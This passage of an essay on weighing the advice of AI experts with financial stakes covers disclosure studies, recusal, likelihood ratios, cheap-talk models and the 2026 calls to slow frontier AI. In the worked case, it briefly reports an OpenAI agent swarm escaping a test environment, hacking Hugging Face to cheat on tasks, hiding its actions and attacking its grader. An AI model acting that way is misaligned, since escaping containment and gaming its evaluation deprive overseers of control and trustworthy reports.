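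When an engineer says that an alarming test used too few trials, a chair can ask whether the number of trials would have bothered her if the model had passed. If the chair also asks for reasons on the other side, it is best to ask for only a few. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. This probably happened because they found the list hard to finish and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were weak.

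The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect an unreasoned preference for the way things are. Someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad is asked whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If they say yes, they should explain why the present amount is best.

An interviewer can ask an expert who opposes slowing AI progress by 20% whether speeding it up by 20% would be better. Rejecting both changes implies that the current speed is about right. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because the speed results from investment and competition, and nobody chose it for safety. The test also works for dates: if an expert wants audits to start in 2030, the interviewer can ask whether they would vote to delay them until 2030 if the law already required them in 2027.

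People can have good reasons to prefer the current speed, because they have made plans around it and a sudden change in either direction could be harmful. The test also doesn't help with someone who just wants AI to go faster, since that person has no attachment to the current speed.

A third question, which tests financial interest more directly, is whether the expert would give the same answer if a rival company gained. Suppose an Anthropic employee supports audits in 2027 under a standard that Anthropic already meets. The chair could describe an equally strict standard that OpenAI already meets and that Anthropic would need two years to reach. If the employee then prefers 2029, the chair should ask what has changed about the danger to the public.

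This works like swapping the sponsor of a policy in a survey, but an expert who sees the question's purpose can just repeat the same date. The answer might also change for a good reason, such as the rival having weaker security. The question is most useful for getting an expert to state a reason that other people can check.

### Commitments made in advance

A legislature can pass a rule now that takes effect once a model crosses a stated threshold. People can then agree on the threshold before they know when that will happen or which company will have built the model. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a similar case for conditional pauses in 2023. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away gives up little by agreeing to stop if one appears, so a conditional pause can win support from people who would reject an immediate one.

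The difficulty is deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a pause begins when a model completes 80% of the tasks it would need to copy itself to another computer. Testers try three set-ups and get 74%, 79% and 83%. The company points out that the average is below 80%, while campaigners point to the 83%. Both describe the results correctly, but each has chosen the figure that suits them, so the rule should have said which set-up counts.

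Some conditions are much vaguer. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely. In a November 2026 passage that Lifland quotes, he wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But the people who would have to change their minds would lose the most by doing so.

Geoffrey Irving made a related point that month in a dispute about whether one company should pause on its own. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that conditional pauses are not strictly easier for companies to accept than a pause that starts now, although supporters of conditional pauses often assume they are easier. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence, including guesses about how its rivals will respond, and Irving says companies don't tend to act on such evidence. Ambiguous evidence also leaves the most room for motivated reasoning, so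 a condition that needs a lot of interpretation lets self-interest influence the decision that the commitment was supposed to protect from it.

Handing the decision to outsiders may not be enough. Under one version of pacing, a company must convince independent auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if it can't. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects auditors to rely on "unprincipled judgements" under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies to carry on as before with the auditors' approval, which would be regulatory capture. This forecast is plausible, given how auditors have behaved in other industries.

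Individuals can make advance commitments too. Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028*, from mid-2025, proposes that people who worry about AI commit to pausing and seriously reconsidering their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels "basically like it does today". Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price, given before panic or hope can interfere. Valentine is concerned that disaster can seem to be just around the corner for decades, and suspects that emotional distress may be feeding this impression in ways people would find hard to notice in themselves.

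The proposal has two weaknesses as a test. Valentine admits to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". By late 2026, AI had advanced enough that a worried person could say the condition won't be met, while a sceptic could say that the warnings keep getting louder and no disaster has come. The date was also too early for many of the people the proposal addressed. One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* replied that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so a quiet 2028 would be what those people had predicted.

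A personal commitment works better if it is tied to the person's own forecast. Someone who wants a pause now because they expect AI to automate most AI research by the end of 2027 could write down how many years they would push back the pause if this hasn't happened by then. Someone who thinks audits can wait until 2030 could name the incident that would lead them to move the date to 2028. An expert may still abandon the commitment, but will have to explain why in public.

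The legislature should name a policy's test, who runs it, the deadline and, most importantly, what happens if the result is unclear. If audits start in 2028 unless an independent panel finds that no model has crossed the threshold, an unclear result brings the audits into force. If audits start only when the panel finds that a model has crossed it, an unclear result delays them. Writing this down in advance stops interested parties from later choosing the interpretation that suits them.

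### Disclosing a stake

Karnofsky began his 2023 essay by stating that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that, if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately. But he was unsure about partial pauses, and he supported "responsible scaling policies", in which companies set their own conditions for stopping.

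Karnofsky's disclosure is unusually clear, but readers can't tell from it how much to discount what he wrote. A worldwide pause would probably have cost his family money. Policies that companies write for themselves might have protected that money by making stricter rules less likely, though he said he wanted regulation to go further than the companies did. Readers who know about his stake can examine his case for company policies more closely, but they still have to decide whether it is right.

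Other disclosures are less informative. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) notes that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself. This disclosure does not include the size of his stake.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to listeners, who saw it only briefly from about three feet away. The listeners earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the results for 147 students and six jars, which were worth $18.16 on average:

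| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, listener not told | Adviser gains from high guesses, listener told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Listener's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Listener's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Listeners who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, while the advice had risen by $4. Their average guess was close to the true value only because people tended to underestimate the jars' value. Individual guesses were further off than without disclosure.

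Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, and because they want to make up for how much they expect the listener to discount their advice. Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that someone was trying to push their answers in a particular direction made no significant difference.

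A second study used houses, whose prices people could estimate better. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. A later replication also found that advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed. Disclosure had little effect on listeners' estimates in the replication, but in the two studies combined, it left listeners with less money.

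Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that those experiments made lying unrealistically obvious, because advisers knew the range in which the true value lay and listeners could often see afterwards that the advice had been outside it. Disclosure works less well when an adviser could have given the same advice honestly. This is the case for judgments about when to adopt AI policies, since nobody can prove that "audits can wait until 2030" is a lie. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers believed that clients should come first, and increase it where they believed that self-interest came first. AI experts who advise legislators have no shared rule that the client comes first.

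Listeners may even follow advice more often after a disclosure, because refusing the advice feels like accusing the adviser. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which advisers earned a reward if people chose the worse of two lotteries. The share of people who followed the advice was 52% when advisers kept quiet about the reward and 81% when they disclosed it, although people said they trusted the advice less after the disclosure. In follow-up experiments, the share who followed the advice fell from 84% to 52% when a third party revealed the conflict of interest, and from 88% to 50% when people could change their choice after the adviser had left.

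These results suggest that at a hearing, a clerk should announce the experts' stakes, and legislators should record their own views privately after the experts have gone. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested another remedy, presenting biased advice directly beside unbiased advice. A committee could place a company's cost estimate next to one from someone with no stake, if it can find such a person.

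Readers' reactions to disclosure vary widely. In a trial that Maderer (2019) reports for Carnegie Mellon University, telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not change how they rated the papers. By contrast, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, found that a disclosed conflict reduced trust in economics papers by 28% on average. A $1 million consulting fee reduced trust by 44%, not much more than the 37% for a $10,000 fee. The company's right to review the results mattered more. Trust fell by 52% if a company that had supplied the data kept that right, and rose by 12% if it had waived it. A disclosure form for AI experts should therefore ask whether a company could have changed or blocked their findings, as well as what it paid them.

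People can also discount an expert's advice too much. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, point out that listeners may trust advisers who disclose a conflict of interest less than they deserve, even when their advice is good. This could happen to an engineer who correctly reports that a proposed test doesn't work.

### Who should step aside

Removing an expert's stake is more reliable than disclosing it. *Nothing to Declare* found in experiments that disclosure helps when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. A legislature could therefore announce its disclosure rules well before it chooses a panel, so that academics have time to turn down consulting contracts. An employee paid in company shares cannot avoid the conflict as easily.

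The remaining option is recusal, in which a person with a stake takes no part in a decision. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove much of a panel's knowledge, because few outsiders have worked with unreleased models. Whether recusal is worthwhile depends on how large the bias is compared with the knowledge lost.

Suppose a panel wants to know how many years it will take to build an audit system. It asks four company experts, whose estimates are typically off by a year in either direction and also share a bias of half a year too long. It also asks four outsiders, whose estimates have no shared bias but are typically off by three years. If individual errors are otherwise independent, the expected squared error of a group's average is its bias squared plus the variance of a single estimate divided by four. That is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the company experts and 9/4 = 2.25 for the outsiders,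 so the company experts' average is much more accurate despite their bias. The outsiders would do better if the company experts' bias exceeded about 1.4 years. With a bias of two years, for example, the company experts' expected squared error would be 4.25.

This favours company experts on questions where they know much more than outsiders, such as how long a test takes to run, but not on how much harm is worth risking for faster medical progress, where inside knowledge gives them little advantage.

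American drug regulation offers some evidence on what recusal would change. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings of Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug, but it wouldn't have changed which side won at any meeting the researchers could check. They couldn't measure how far members with conflicts had persuaded the others before the vote.

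A legislature can draw on most of what people with large stakes know by letting them testify before an expert panel and answer its questions, but not vote on its recommendation or help draft it. These witnesses will still influence the result through the facts they choose to mention, so the panel should also hear from people with opposing stakes and have the power to request documents. The same rule should apply to everyone with a large stake. If shareholders can't vote because they gain from delay, the head of a safety nonprofit, who gains from alarm, shouldn't vote either.

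## Deciding how much weight an interested expert deserves

The sixth and last step is to estimate how informative a statement is, given who made it. Most listeners can't choose who speaks to them. A journalist gets whichever expert answers the phone, and a legislator who has kept shareholders off a panel will still read their articles. These listeners would lose information if they ignored an expert's stake or dismissed the expert because of it.

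### One answer from three experts

A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely someone is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. To use it, a listener turns their starting belief into odds, multiplies by the ratio, and turns the result back into a probability.

Suppose a legislator's adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that yearly audits of frontier AI companies should start now, or odds of 1 to 1. An expert with nothing at stake says "now". The adviser estimates that such experts say "now" 80% of the time when starting now is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The ratio of these rates is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and multiplying the original odds by 4 gives 4 to 1, which raises the adviser's belief to 80%.

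An expert who owns an auditing firm would say "now" more often whether or not it was right, and an expert whom audits would cost money would say it less often. With invented figures for all three:

| Expert who says "now" | Chance of saying it if right | Chance of saying it if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Adviser's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| Gains from "now" | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.36 | 58% |
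| Loses from "now" | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% |

The auditor's answer is weak evidence because she would probably have given it whether or not audits were due. The expert who loses from audits has made a statement against interest, a judgment that would hurt her if others acted on it. She says "not yet" half the time even when audits are due, but she hardly ever says "now" by mistake, so her "now" is stronger evidence than the neutral expert's.

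The same figures apply to the engineer with company shares who says "not yet". If audits would cost her money, she gives that answer 95% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Her answer is still evidence, but it is weaker than a neutral expert's. It lowers the adviser's belief in "now" from 50% to 34%, while a neutral expert's "not yet" would have lowered it to 20%.

Sometimes the adviser can't tell which answer an expert's stake favors, since audits may hurt a company's shareholders or help them. If both are equally likely, the adviser should average the chances that the expert would say "now" in each case. The average is 0.725 if "now" is right and 0.375 if it is wrong, a ratio of 1.93, which gives a 66% belief that "now" is right. This is lower than 74%, the midpoint of the beliefs the adviser would hold in the two cases, because an expert who has said "now"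 is three times as likely to gain from acting now as to lose from it.

If five experts who gain from audits judge the question independently and all say "now", the adviser multiplies the odds by 1.36 five times and reaches 82%, barely more than one neutral expert's "now" would have justified. The adviser should stay at 58% if all five took their view from the same memo, because their answers then count as only one opinion.

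### Where the numbers could come from

Nobody has measured these chances for AI policy. Researchers would need many past judgments by people with a known stake, and would need to know which were right, which is rarely possible for judgments about timing. A poll alone isn't enough. If 82.5% of auditing firm owners said "now", that would fit the 0.95 and 0.7 in the example, but it would fit 0.83 and 0.82 just as well, in which case their answer would be almost no evidence about the right time to act.

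Evidence later settled some medical questions, such as whether passive smoking is harmful, so we can check how often experts were wrong. Of the reviews described earlier, 94% of those by people with tobacco industry ties wrongly found no harm, compared with 13% of the others. Even if industry-linked reviewers would always have found no harm had passive smoking been harmless, the likelihood ratio for that finding would be only 1/0.94, or about 1.06. An industry-linked review that found no harm should therefore have raised a reader's belief that passive smoking was harmless from 50% to no more than 52%. For one of the other reviews, the limit was 88%. Tobacco companies picked their reviewers, so it would be a mistake to apply the 94% figure to everyone who works in AI, but the example shows that an expert's conclusion can provide almost no evidence.

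The adviser's belief depends heavily on how often an expert says "now" when that answer is wrong. If the auditor does so 50% of the time instead of 70%, the adviser's belief rises to 66%. If she does so 90% of the time, it rises only to 51%. For the expert who loses from audits, raising the chance of a mistaken "now" from 5% to 20% lowers the adviser's belief from 91% to 71%.

The 82% figure for five independent experts is even more sensitive to its assumptions. If there is a 50% chance that everyone who gains from audits says "now" regardless of the facts, five such answers raise the adviser's belief only to 60%. The result also depends on the starting belief. An adviser who begins at 20% ends at 25% after hearing the auditor and at 71% after hearing the expert who loses from audits.

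It is best to try a low and a high value for each probability and see whether the recommendation changes. An adviser who would back audits if more than 55% confident shouldn't do so on the auditor's word alone, because reasonable estimates put that confidence anywhere from 51% to 66%.

### Why interested experts can only be vague

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener can't check. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A well-informed speaker sends a message to a listener, whose action then affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that when the two want somewhat different things, the speaker can credibly report only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better the closer the speaker's preferences are to the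 listener's own.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, works through a version of the model that is simple enough to apply to audits. Suppose the right start date is equally likely to be any time from the start of 2027 through the end of 2036. The engineer knows the date and the legislature doesn't. She wants audits to start a year after the right date, and both sides dislike large misses much more than small ones.

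If the legislature believed any exact date the expert gave, she would add a year to the right date. The legislature would expect this and subtract a year, so she would add two. The legislature therefore can't rely on an exact date, but it can rely on her saying "before 2030" or "after 2030". If she says "before", it picks the middle of that range, which is mid-2028. If she says "after", it picks mid-2033. When the right date is the start of 2030, she would like the start of 2031, which is two and a half years from both choices, so they suit her equally. She prefers mid-2028 when the right date is earlier and mid-2033 when it is later, so she answers honestly in every case.

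| How much later than is right she wants audits | The most she can credibly tell the legislature |
|---|---|
| Three months | Which of four ranges the date is in: 2027, 2028–29, 2030–32 or 2033–36 |
| One year | Whether the date is before or after the start of 2030 |
| Two and a half years or more | Nothing |

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that people's messages in a laboratory test became less informative as their preferences diverged.

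The model describes strategic statements by a speaker who knows the truth. But an engineer who has convinced herself that a later date is right will state that date precisely and sincerely. The likelihood ratio applies to both strategic and sincere speakers, because it depends only on how often people with her stake say "not yet" when it is right and when it is wrong.

Even a speaker with a strong bias can be informative on a question where the bias doesn't favor either answer. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a shop wants to sell a customer one of two goods and doesn't care which. If it praises both, the customer learns nothing and buys half the time. If it says which is better, it has no reason to lie, and the customer buys two thirds of the time. A committee could likewise ask a company that opposes all audits which of two equally expensive audit standards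 would catch more problems. This works only if the company has no preference between them, so the committee should check whether one standard would hurt a rival more than the other would.

### Paying to be believed

Costly acts are more informative than talk because fewer people would do them without meaning it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, explains that a resolved person can be told apart from bluffers by doing something bluffers would find too costly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI policy and distinguishes between kinds of cost. A government or company incurs a sunk cost whatever happens next, as with a licensing scheme. It ties its hands by making a public promise, such as a commitment to test its models, which is costly only if broken. An expert who gives up shares has incurred a sunk cost, while one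 who publicly stakes their reputation on a date has tied their hands.

A statement against interest may cost the speaker less than it seems to. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho wrote online that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell shares when they could. Fortune (2026) reported that Ho held about $700,000 in shares. If the posts had lowered the share price by 1%, he would have lost $7,000, and one person can rarely expect to move a price even that far. The posts are good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but they are less impressive than they would be if he had put the full $700,000 at risk.

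### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI forecasts were discussed earlier, showed his independence in a way that is harder to fake, by putting his own money at risk. TIME reports that he joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement that OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign. It forbade them from ever criticizing the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

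Kokotajlo refused. He wrote in a forum thread started by the user simeon_c that the shares probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME put their value at about $2 million.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity. OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Altman then acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so and said the company was changing it. simeon_c later wrote that OpenAI had given Kokotajlo his shares back. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed him in 2025, accordingly says that he risked the money. Keeping the equity hardly weakens the evidence about his sincerity, which depends on what he expected to lose when he refused.

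A hypothetical example shows how much weight such evidence deserves. Suppose half the people who leave AI companies with a warning are sincere and half are bluffing, and that 20% of the sincere people would risk a fortune to be able to speak, but only 1% of the bluffers would. Someone who takes that risk is then about 95% likely to be sincere. Suppose also that sincere experts are as accurate as the neutral expert in the first example, while bluffers always say "now". An adviser who starts at 50% and hears "now" should move to 59% if the speaker has risked nothing, and to 77% if the speaker has risked a fortune.

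Even complete proof that an expert is sincere would raise the adviser's confidence only to 80%, because sincere experts are right 80% of the time. If they were right only 60% of the time, the limit would be 60%, however much money they gave up. People who sacrifice a fortune are probably surer of their views than their colleagues are, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

Kokotajlo's refusal is therefore good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right. His claims were also fairly narrow. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and that he wanted to remain free to criticize it, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. This doesn't tell us when audits should start.

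In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying charges thin, though it noted that agreements with OpenAI prevented employees from saying more. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Test records could settle who was right about that in a way that his willingness to lose $2 million couldn't. The forecasts he has published since are a better test of his accuracy, because other people can score them.

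Non-disparagement agreements also make former employees' silence hard to interpret. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, most departing employees probably signed, and those who did took on unlimited liability for any harm to the company's finances or reputation. Suppose 90% of worried former employees under such an agreement keep quiet, and 98% of unworried ones do. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a particular person was worried, that person's silence lowers the estimate only to 48%, so readers shouldn't assume that quiet former staff are satisfied.

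### What replaces the money

A person who gives up money can still have a stake. simeon_c proposed that people who fund AI safety work should give Kokotajlo money or "social reward", and later wrote that the 85% figure had made him "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter". Another participant argued that signing a broad agreement of this kind should probably disqualify a person from leading roles in AI safety, and thought Kokotajlo had a decent chance of getting such a role. Refusing to sign may therefore have helped his career among his allies.

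These rewards don't explain his choice well, since most came afterwards and he wrote at the time that he was a bit scared of media attention. They matter more for judging what he has said since. He later started the AI Futures Project, whose standing grows if more people share its concern about AI. His refusal is evidence of what he believed in 2024, but listeners should judge his statements in 2026 by the stakes he has now. A person can also give up one stake and keep another. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 before his shares there vested, but still held shares in OpenAI.

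If allies reliably compensate people for speaking out, later refusals to sign will be less informative. Suppose the chance that a bluffer would refuse rises from 1% to 5% as a result. In the example above, the adviser who hears "now" from someone who refused would then move to 70% instead of 77%. Paying people may still be worthwhile because it would produce more warnings, including from sincere employees who can't afford to lose most of what their family owns.

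### When the speaker hardly matters

So far the adviser has had only the expert's word, which philosophers call testimony. But if the expert gives an argument that the adviser can check, rejecting it because of who made it is a mistake.

Suppose the engineer says, "Audits can't start this year. There are 12 qualified auditors in the country. Each audit takes four of them six months, so they can do six a year, and the bill requires ten." The adviser can count the auditors, ask how long an audit takes and do the arithmetic. If the figures are right, six audits a year is the limit whether or not the engineer owns shares, so discounting her argument because of her stake would make no sense.

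Her stake does suggest where to look for gaps in her argument. She has no incentive to mention that firms could hire security testers from banks, or that the law could start with the six largest companies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two traditional models of such situations: cheap talk, in which a speaker can say anything, and verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. An interested expert with a checkable argument is close to the second case, so the listener should worry mainly about what she left out. A good remedy is to show her argument to someone with the opposite stake and ask what is missing.

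Many arguments contain some testimony. If the engineer adds that "the unreleased models I've seen aren't dangerous enough to justify a rushed audit", the adviser can't check this without access to the models. The adviser should accept the calculation about auditors once somebody has verified it, and apply the discount only to her claim about the models. If the case for waiting fails without that claim, it still depends on her word.

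Courts and science restrict which evidence counts, partly because everyone has biases and conflicts of interest. An essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence points out that personal virtue is harder to verify than whether a scientist published a plan in advance or whether others can reproduce the result. But strict standards can delay agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, roughly 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. The essay warns that equally strict standards for AI could have fatal results because the technology changes so fast. It cites a METR trial comparing programmers with and without AI tools, which broke down when participants began dropping out or switching tasks to avoid working without AI.

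Anyone deciding on audits this year will have to rely partly on testimony, but they can rely on it less by asking companies for test results instead of assurances. If a company could easily publish its results and doesn't, that is some evidence that they aren't reassuring.

### Applying the same discount to allies

Suspicion of an expert can itself come from motivated reasoning. People notice bias in others much more easily than in themselves, and a listener who dislikes an expert's conclusion will be keener to find out who pays her. The stake they find may be real, but it is a mistake to look for stakes on only one side, or to discount an opponent's view more than an ally's when both have the same stake.

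People can still favor their own side when they estimate likelihood ratios. Suppose a campaigner for early audits is 50% sure that audits should start now, and then hears from two people. An engineer who would lose money from audits says "not yet", and the director of a safety nonprofit whose grants depend on public concern says "now". The campaigner assumes that the engineer would say "not yet" 95% of the time if waiting were right and 90% of the time if it were wrong, so her answer barely changes his estimate. But he treats the director as a neutral expert, who would be about four times as likely to say "now" if that were right as if it were wrong. He ends up 79% sure that audits should start now.

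The problem becomes clear when the campaigner applies the same discount to an ally with a similar stake. If both people give the answer that suits them 95% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, their statements cancel out and the campaigner stays at 50%. The whole 29-point rise therefore came from uneven suspicion. A supporter of the company who made the opposite assumptions would end up at 21% after hearing the same two statements.

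The first example in this section fails the test. The expert who gains if the policy is adopted now says "now" 70% of the time when that is the wrong answer, but the expert who loses says "not yet" only 50% of the time when that is the wrong answer. The example gives no reason to treat the second expert as more honest. If she also said "not yet" 70% of the time when it was wrong, hearing her say "now" would raise the adviser's belief to 86%, not 91%.

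A listener can sometimes fairly discount one expert's opinion more than another's. Shares worth ten years' salary are a bigger stake than a grant that pays for one year, and an expert whose past forecasts leaned towards her own interest deserves more suspicion than one whose forecasts didn't. But the listener should be willing to accept the same reason for a discount when an opponent gives it. A listener who has worked out what both experts stand to lose can fairly discount the one with more at stake, but shouldn't discount an expert just for belonging to a rival group.

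It helps to decide how much to discount an interested expert's answer before hearing it. A journalist who knows only the expert's stake can write down how far a "now" and a "not yet" would each change her mind about audits. If either answer would change it, the other must change it in the opposite direction. There is no point in asking the expert if neither answer could count in favour of audits. Someone who opposes them, for example, might take the expert's "now" as a plot to burden smaller rivals and "not yet" as an insider's admission that audits aren't needed.

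## A worked case: the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

It is easier to decide in advance how much to discount the judgment of an expert with a stake in the outcome when the expert is hypothetical. Real experts can have several interests that conflict with each other. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for a slowdown in the work that had made their companies valuable. Some listeners took the request as an admission that the work was dangerous, while others thought it was meant to promote the companies' products.

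### From the summer to the end of November

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI lost control of a swarm of AI agents in the summer of 2026, and the agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but they hid what they were doing and tried to break into the program that graded them.

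In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts had reached 100 million people. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An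 Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the pseudonymous software blogger paddo, quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed readily and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously. The White House pushed back, and critics in Beijing called the essay fearmongering. That weekend, Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering. AI stocks fell in the following days.

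The White House later took limited steps in the same direction. It agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended that companies admit outside evaluators, which Amodei had proposed in September.

Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale on November 19. The sale raised about $81 billion, the most on record, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Five days later, in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) described Pachocki's idea of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei published his second essay, which included principles for a law, on November 30.

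### What Amodei claimed about timing

Amodei's September proposal fits the four parts of a timing question. The policy is pacing, under which companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He wants it to start now, and Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The alternative is to continue at the present speed. The outcome he wants is a much smaller risk of disaster, without losing AI's benefits or the American lead.

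Amodei also had to explain why he hadn't asked for this sooner. Campaigners called for a pause in 2023, but he writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong. He therefore thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if it comes before models reach critical levels of capability.

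Suppose researchers learn one unit a month about safety from 2023 models and five units a month from 2026 models. A six-month pause then yields 6 units in 2023 and 30 in 2026. Pausing in 2023 would also have delayed the better models by six months, so it would have given researchers no extra time to study them. Amodei is saying, in terms of the earlier timing model, that *r*, the share of harm a slowdown would prevent, was close to zero in 2023 and is much higher now.

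This argument is weaker for work that doesn't need capable models. Training an auditor or negotiating a treaty takes about the same time whichever models exist, and a pause in 2023 would have given people six more months for such work before dangerous models arrived. The employees who signed the July statement wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools for pacing. Governments and companies could have started building some of those tools in 2023, with or without a pause.

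The claim about 2026 is true only if lessons from current models carry over to more capable ones, companies spend the extra time on safety, and competitors, including Chinese ones, don't use it to overtake them. The slowdown also has to come soon enough. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. On that estimate, a law that took effect in 2028 would come too late for that danger.

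If he has sincerely held this view throughout, he should have said different things at different dates:

| Date | What the view predicts | What Amodei said |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Worry and safety research, but no call to slow down | He worked on safety at OpenAI and hoped that rival developers would cooperate |
| 2023 | No pause yet, a stated condition for slowing down later, and early work on the tools | He argued for regulation in testimony to the Senate |
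| June 2026 | Stronger demands as models begin to act on their own | He wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" |
| September 2026 | Slow down now | He proposed pacing |
| From 2027 | The same or tighter limits, even if Anthropic falls behind | Not yet known |

The record fits fairly well, but the entry for 2023 is incomplete. The comparison with bacteria dates from 2026, when Amodei already knew how the models had developed. A statement from 2023 of what would later justify a slowdown would be much better evidence. An adviser could look for one in the scaling policies that Karnofsky defended that year, in which companies set their own conditions for stopping, and compare Anthropic's conditions with the reasons Amodei gave in 2026.

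Amodei's explanations also differ. In the June essay, he gave a political reason, writing that Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls because these "felt like all that was possible". In September, he said the extra time would have been useless. Both could be true, since the first explains what he asked for and the second explains why he didn't want a pause. But if politics was the main obstacle, stronger rules might have been worth having years earlier.

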